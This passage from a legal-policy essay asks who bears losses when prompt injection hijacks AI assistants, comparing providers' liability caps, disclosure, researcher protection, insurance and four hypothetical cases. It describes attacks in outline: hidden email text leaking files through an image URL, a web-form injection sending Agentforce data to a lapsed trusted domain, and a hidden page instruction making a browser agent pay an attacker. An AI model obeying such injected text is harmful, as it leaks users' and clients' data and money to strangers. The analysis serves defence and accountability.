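A product name alone can leave readers unsure who is affected. Microsoft listed the product affected by CoSnitch as "Copilot Web". Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), apparently referring to the same flaw, described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise. Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026) cites Microsoft's statement to another outlet that the flaw did not affect enterprise customers. Microsoft should have included this in the advisory, though an employee could still have connected a personal Copilot account to a work mailbox.

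The accounting firm most needs the dates and the search results. It may have to decide whether its clients' data leaked and whether to notify them, and "fully mitigated" gives it no information about the months before the fix. Providers can reasonably leave out the working attack text or the exact gap in a filter, because those details could help attackers find the next variant. That reason doesn't apply to dates, affected plans or findings from the logs. Providers can also send the more sensitive details privately to their business customers.

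### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers' testing of these products looks much like hacking, and in the US the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical locks on software, with an exemption for good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a broader exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

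The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for good-faith research, though the government said in December 2025 that it was considering one. Portugal changed its cybercrime law that same month to protect researchers who report flaws promptly and keep within set limits. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, but it does not give immunity to the people who send them.

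Researchers therefore rely mostly on "safe harbour" promises, in which a company agrees not to sue anyone who follows its rules. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, and injection tests usually involve several companies. Brave's demonstration used a Reddit comment, a Gmail inbox and a Perplexity account, so a promise from Perplexity would not have stopped Reddit or Google from suing. Researchers reduce the risk by attacking their own accounts with invented data. Khan, for example, tested on a copy of Cline's repository.

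A company can also punish a researcher by closing her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Researchers outside large security firms most need the protection against suspension, because losing access to the assistant ends their work on it. If the promise covers only what the bounty programme accepts, a researcher who reports a jailbreak or a flaw in a user-approved extension may have no protection, even if the report is useful.

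## How loss is divided between platform, business customer and user

A criminal who exploits a flaw before researchers discover it rarely pays for the loss, because his victims seldom find him. Some victims have a claim against the provider under negligence, data protection or product safety law. But the provider's contract usually moves much of the loss to its customers, and the provider may also argue that a user who saw a warning, changed a setting or pressed "approve" accepted the risk.

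### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what the company's agents do and share on their behalf. Users must supervise the agent as closely as the task requires, monitor their accounts and report payment errors to their bank. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026. Microsoft's (2025) terms for the consumer version of Copilot make the user "solely responsible" for Copilot's actions and their consequences. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions".

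None of these clauses mentions injected content. Microsoft refers to "prompt-based manipulation" elsewhere in its terms, but only as something users must not do.

Microsoft defines actions as tasks that Copilot carries out "at your request", and Anthropic defines them as based on the user's inputs. If a user asks for a summary of her mail and an injected prompt makes the assistant email tax documents, she could argue that these definitions do not cover the email because she did not request it. The companies could answer that her request started the process. Courts in the EU and the UK must interpret unclear consumer terms in the consumer's favour, so she would have the stronger argument there.

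| Terms | Who answers for the agent's actions | Most the company will pay | Must the user cover claims against the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | The user | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Only if the user is a business |
| OpenAI, consumers in Europe | The user | No fixed amount | No |
| Anthropic, consumers | The user | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Yes |
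| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | The user | Set in a separate agreement | Yes |

For someone who pays $20 a month, liability is limited to $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, also disclaim any promise that users' content will be secure. They require most disputes to go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, and few people would start an arbitration over $240.

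OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are much more generous to consumers. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, and takes responsibility for losses it causes that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms. It has written that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, so it could hardly call a loss from an injection unforeseeable. It would more likely rely on an exclusion for events beyond its reasonable control, since a stranger wrote the hostile text. That exclusion looks weak if a simple block on outgoing mail would have stopped the attack. A user in Dublin might therefore recover her whole loss, while a user in Boston with the same product and loss could recover at most $240.

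Anthropic writes that it would not offer its services without its limits on liability. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to European consumers without a fixed cap, which suggests that providers can operate without one, though European law gave OpenAI little choice. Even in Europe, the fixed cap applies to anyone who uses the personal service for business, such as a self-employed accountant in Paris who asks ChatGPT to sort her clients' letters.

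Google's position also seems to vary by region. Loyal Agents, in a survey of four consumer assistants, found that Google offers Gemini "as is" and caps its liability. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found that Google was the only one of six companies without an "as is" disclaimer. They read the terms as EU consumers, which probably explains the difference.

Pandit and colleagues examined 21 documents from six companies, as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six companies made users liable for both what they typed and what the model produced, accepted no liability for either, and gave users no guidance on how to meet that responsibility. Pandit and colleagues think such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, because users can't see into the model and so can't control it. They also had trouble finding some of the terms. For example, Microsoft's link to the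 Copilot terms led to a marketing page.

### The accounting firm's contract

Business terms also shift loss to the customer. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months' fees, with some exceptions.

If the accounting firm's email provider has the same cap, and the firm pays $30 a month for each of its 30 staff, the cap is $10,800. If the leak costs $150,000 in investigation, legal advice and compensation, the firm has to pay the other $139,200 itself. It may not recover the $10,800 either. OpenAI's business terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude indirect and consequential damages for both sides, and a provider with similar terms could argue that the compensation the firm paid to its clients was an indirect loss.

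The firm may also have to pay the provider. OpenAI's standard business terms include an indemnity, under which the business agrees to cover claims that third parties bring over its use of the service. If the client sued a provider with such a clause, the provider could pass her claim on to the firm. The firm's own claim against the provider would still be subject to the cap.

OpenAI indemnifies its larger business customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but the indemnity in its service terms doesn't cover leaked data. It also excludes beta features and cases where the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature. Companies often release agents as betas or previews first, so the customer has the least protection early on, before the product has been thoroughly tested.

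In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 advises buyers to negotiate when a vendor asks for an indemnity. A large bank can do this, but a firm with 30 staff will usually have to accept the standard terms or choose another product. Sanders also expects courts to look to the business that collected the data, because its customers and staff trusted it with that data.

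### Which of these terms would hold up

Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term that a consumer couldn't negotiate doesn't bind her if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to her detriment. In the UK, a company can't exclude its duty to serve consumers with reasonable care and skill, and any limit on its liability has to be fair. A court could well strike out a clause that made a user responsible for an action that a stranger ordered and the provider could have blocked, but it would probably uphold one that made her responsible for checking a letter she had asked the assistant to draft.

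Businesses get less protection, and the EU directive doesn't cover them. UK law requires a standard-form limit on liability for negligence to be reasonable, but courts tend to hold commercial buyers to what they signed, particularly if they could have insured against the loss. US courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses. California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm, and its courts usually refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence. Leaving a known leak open for months might count as gross negligence, but missing a new one would not.

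A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so none of these caps apply to the client whose tax documents leaked. The contract between the firm and the provider determines which of them ultimately bears the cost of her data protection claim, but it does not reduce the claim.

### Does a warned user accept the risk?

Courts have long accepted that someone who knowingly and freely takes a risk may lose the right to claim for the resulting harm. A warning is evidence that the user knew of the risk, but it carries little weight unless the user could understand the danger, avoid it and notice the attack.

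Most warnings do little to help users understand the risk. "Copilot can make mistakes" tells users that the assistant is unreliable, but not that a stranger can control it by email. In the same terms of use, Microsoft told consumers that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only". According to TechRound, a spokesperson later called this legacy language that no longer reflected how people use the product, and promised to change it. A company can hardly rely on a warning after calling it outdated. Anthropic's warnings for its Chrome extension are better because they name the attack and give its success rate, though a user can't easily tell what that rate means for her own mailbox.

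Whether a user can avoid prompt injection depends on who chose to turn on the AI feature. An employee whose firm switched on an inbox assistant can avoid using it, but she can't stop strangers from writing to her. OpenAI advises users to enable an app only if they know and trust it. That is sound advice about malicious apps, but it doesn't help a user who trusts Gmail and receives hostile mail through it.

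Users often cannot notice a prompt injection attack. Anthropic tells users not to rely on the assistant's actions without independently confirming their accuracy, but in a silent leak like EchoLeak, the user has nothing to confirm.

A person who left off OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional safeguard, because OpenAI's early advice said most users didn't need it was not careless, so OpenAI would have a weak argument that they accepted the danger. It could more fairly make that argument against an accounting firm that had received its later advice on sensitive data.

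Approval prompts come closest to real consent, because the user sees and agrees to a particular action, but they work badly when there are too many. Suppose an employee approves 40 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. She will see about one malicious request a year, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and by then approving is a habit. If the assistant asked only before writing to a new outside address, she might see two prompts a day and have some reason to read them. A provider that chooses to ask 40 times a day is partly responsible when she approves a malicious action without reading the prompt.

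An approval should also cover only what the user saw. Hua and colleagues built a system that records each approval together with the exact tool, recipient and message, so that permission to email Alice doesn't extend to a different recipient or a changed message. Courts could sensibly apply the same test to decide what a user approved.

### Sharing the fault

When both sides were careless, courts in England and most US states reduce the victim's damages by her share of the fault. Many of those states give her nothing if her share is half or more, and a few other states give her nothing if she was at fault at all.

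If a user loses $10,000 and a court puts her share at 30%, she has a claim for $7,000. If OpenAI's cap of $240 then applies, she would recover $240 whether her share was 30% or 90%. The user's carelessness therefore matters mostly where the cap doesn't apply, as in a claim by a European consumer. It matters little for third parties such as the client. She did nothing careless, so the employee's mistakes don't reduce her claim.

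### Shared responsibility

Cloud computing went through a similar dispute when businesses first moved their systems onto other companies' servers, and the industry adopted a "shared responsibility" model. The cloud company secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the service. The customer secures what it puts there, including its data, accounts and settings. If a customer makes a storage folder public by mistake, the customer is responsible for the leak.

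The Security Boulevard article proposes extending this model to AI in three layers. For a finished product such as a chatbot, the vendor would be responsible for the platform and its interface, and the customer for how it uses the product, what data it enters and who has access. For browsers, copilots and plug-ins, the vendor would have to isolate outside tools and enforce permissions, while the customer would vet the extensions it installs. A business that builds its own agent on a licensed AI model would be responsible for the agent's design, and the model's developer for the model and its safeguards.

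Such a division would be better than vendors declaring injection out of scope. But the cloud model works because the customer can see and control its part. The customer can check whether a storage folder is public or private, and the setting stays that way. The accounting firm can't examine the assistant's training, its filters or the list of domains it may contact. The provider can also replace the model without notice, as all six companies in the study by Pandit and colleagues are allowed to, so a setting that was safe one month may not be safe the next.

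*Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 alert by Bush and Gray, advises businesses to ask vendors how they filter inputs and outputs and isolate their standing instructions. The firm should ask, but it has no way of checking the answers. It would be fairer to make customers responsible only for what they can both see and change. For the inbox assistant, the firm would be responsible for who has it, which folders it can open and which outside sources the firm connects to it.

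### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more general principle, that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution whenever it is worth the cost. Unlike the Hand formula, which is used to judge whether one defendant should have done more, Calabresi's principle compares the parties and can put a loss on someone who did nothing wrong.

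In the invented Hand example, asking before the assistant emails a new outside address cost the provider and its million users $1 million a year, including lost convenience. If users instead protected themselves by spending one minute every working day checking what the assistant had sent, each would spend about four hours a year. At $30 an hour, that is $125 per user, or $125 million in all, and they would still miss any leak that left no trace in the mailbox. The provider is therefore the cheaper avoider by a factor of more than a hundred.

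The business customer can sometimes prevent the loss more easily than the provider. An administrator may need an hour to block the assistant from client folders, and only the firm knows which folders are sensitive and whether staff need to use the assistant on them. A provider that had to guess would block either too much or too little.

One objection to the principle is that people may become careless if they know somebody else will pay. That is a reason to leave users with a small part of the losses they could have prevented, as payment law does. Another objection is that providers will raise prices to cover the losses, so careful customers will subsidise reckless ones. The principle also does not clearly assign the loss when an attack needs failures by two parties, which is common with injection. In those cases, courts would do better to ask which party's missing precaution would have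 stopped the most attacks.

Parties can agree to a different split, and there is little reason to interfere if both understand the risk. A large customer, for example, might accept a low liability cap in return for a lower price. That reasoning doesn't justify a cap for a consumer who never read the terms or a client who never saw them.

### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so the accounting firm can't use that defence against its client, and neither can the provider. A defendant may still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, or arguing that someone else shares the fault. In an injection case the provider would normally blame the attacker or the firm, and AB 316 doesn't prevent either.

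In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a statute. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

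*Moffatt* was decided by a small-claims tribunal whose decisions set no binding precedent, and it involved no attacker. Its reasoning still applies to a firm that uses an assistant to deal with the public. If an injection made the assistant give a client false advice, the firm could hardly argue that she should have checked it. The case is less useful for dividing the loss between the firm and the company that supplied the assistant, because it didn't concern the chatbot's supplier.

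### Insurance

The firm may hope its insurer will pay. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of the risk from AI agents currently sits in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention nor price it. Insurers call this "silent coverage". It can help the firm, because a policy that covers data theft may also cover theft by prompt injection, but the firm finds out only when it makes a claim.

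Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. According to Bush and Gray, insurers are also asking about AI in renewal questionnaires and may exclude incidents where the customer has no documented risk assessment.

Insurers worry most about many customers losing money at once. Trout and colleagues report that three model developers supply more than 80% of deployments, and recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at those developers. An injection that works on one widely used model could count as such a failure. The provider's cap and the insurer's exclusion might then both apply to the accounting firm's loss. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and would gain from demand for special policies, but several of his co-authors work for large conventional insurers.

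Hua and colleagues suggest a different kind of cover, in which the provider deposits money to back a specific promise. For example, it might promise that its assistant will email only people on an approved list. If the logs show a breach, the user automatically receives a fixed sum. The user also wins the claim if the provider fails to produce the logs within three days. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, or 79.8% when the agent kept better-structured records. It wrongly reported a violation in about 7% of cases.

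The rule on missing logs is the best part because it removes the provider's advantage in holding the evidence. However, the payout matches the user's loss no better than a liability cap does. In the paper's example, the deposit would cover ten claims, so an injection that worked on a thousand mailboxes would leave 990 users waiting. The client couldn't claim at all, since only parties registered for the session can.

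### Case one: a zero-click leak with default settings

An attacker emails an employee of an accounting firm, and the firm's AI assistant leaks a client's tax documents through an image URL, the method used in EchoLeak. The firm has kept the provider's default settings.

The employee did nothing wrong and could not have noticed the attack. The firm chose to use the assistant and could have kept it away from the client folders, but a customer is entitled to assume that a product's default settings are reasonable for its advertised use. Only the provider could see and close the route by which the data left. It should therefore bear nearly all of the loss, whether a court applies the cheapest-cost-avoider principle or asks who was careless.

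The standard contract produces nearly the opposite result. The client's easiest claim is against the firm, whose own claim against the provider is capped at $10,800 and whose insurer may refuse to pay. The provider loses about as much as one customer pays it in a year. Providers of inbox assistants should at least accept a much higher cap for data leaks through channels they control. They could set the cap as a multiple of fees to keep their total liability insurable.

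### Case two: a user who turned off confirmations

An employee gets tired of approving an AI assistant's emails and turns off the approval prompts. A month later, hidden text in a message makes the assistant send the tax documents to a stranger.

The provider will argue that the user removed the safeguard herself, but that matters only if the safeguard would have worked. If the documents had been sent out through an image URL, no confirmation prompt would have appeared, and her choice would be irrelevant. In this case, a prompt would have shown her an unfamiliar address and a list of attachments, and she would quite possibly have stopped the transfer.

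Her share of the loss should then depend on how she turned the prompts off. If she had to open the settings and read that strangers might be able to make the assistant send out her files, she made a real choice. If the assistant offered a "don't ask again" button after the fifteenth prompt of the morning, the provider's design led her to turn them off. Whatever she chose, the provider should have kept the prompt for new outside addresses. A business customer that lets staff change such a setting is also at fault.

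The firm could reasonably bear a substantial part of the loss, because the employee acted in the course of her work, and the provider a smaller part. OpenAI's requirement of oversight "appropriate to the task" would support that split. If she were a consumer using her own mailbox, she would recover less of her own loss. The client should not recover less in either case.

### Case three: a business that connected a public web form

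A firm links the enquiry form on its website to an assistant that can also search its client records. Someone types an instruction into the form, and the assistant sends out a list of clients.

The firm created the danger here by letting anyone on the internet write to an assistant with access to private records, much as Cline did with its issue tracker. It could easily have avoided the loss by giving the assistant that reads the form no access to the client files. It should also have expected people to try to manipulate the assistant. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 CVs in which about 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. More than 90% of those hidden passages listed invented skills and experience rather than instructions, so fewer than 200 CVs contained commands, but even these came from people who only wanted a job.

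The provider is sometimes at fault. In September 2025 the security firm Noma Security published a prompt injection attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Text in the description field of a web form led an agent to send customer data to an address on Salesforce's list of trusted domains. The domain's registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for $5. Business customers could not have been expected to check that list for lapsed domains.

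The business customer should bear most of the loss if the data leaked through something it had set up, such as an automatic reply to anyone who fills in a public form. The provider should bear most of it if the data leaked through a route the provider had said was blocked. A provider that sells a ready-made connection between public forms and client records without explaining the danger should bear a good part of the loss in either case.

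### Case four: a payment made by a hijacked agent

A user asks a browser agent to buy a birthday present. A page the agent visits contains a hidden instruction, and the agent pays the attacker $900 from the user's account.

OpenAI and Microsoft send the user to her bank or card issuer to dispute payments. That may be good advice, since payment law protects her far more than the companies' terms do. In the EU, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, and she bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In the US, a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer is normally at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it. For credit cards, the limit is $50.

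The hard question is whether the payment was unauthorised. The user gave the agent her payment details and told it to buy something. Under the US rules on bank transfers, a consumer who hands her card to another person is generally responsible for what that person does with it until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The bank could argue that the same rule applies to an agent. She could answer that an agent isn't a person and that the attacker, who had no authority, initiated the transfer. Both arguments are reasonable, and the rules predate such agents.

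The answer is clearer if she confirmed the payment, because European banks must tie the confirmation code for an online payment to a particular amount and payee. If her phone showed $900 and a stranger's name and she confirmed, she probably authorised the payment, even though the agent had been fooled. UK banks must reimburse many customers, up to £85,000, when fraudsters trick them into making bank transfers, but it is unclear whether this rule applies when the fraudster deceived only the software.

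If the user gets a refund, the loss falls on the bank or the merchant's side of the payment, although neither could see the page containing the injected prompt. The agent's provider could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, for example by letting the agent pay only the shop the user had chosen. If providers can leave such losses to the banks, they have too little reason to build that check. Banks will probably either require providers by contract to cover the losses or block all payments from agents.

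The accounting firm would be worse off than the consumer if the agent had used the firm's account. The US limits protect only consumer accounts, and EU banks can contract out of much of the protection for business customers. In the US, the bank usually owes nothing for a business transfer if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm had agreed to.
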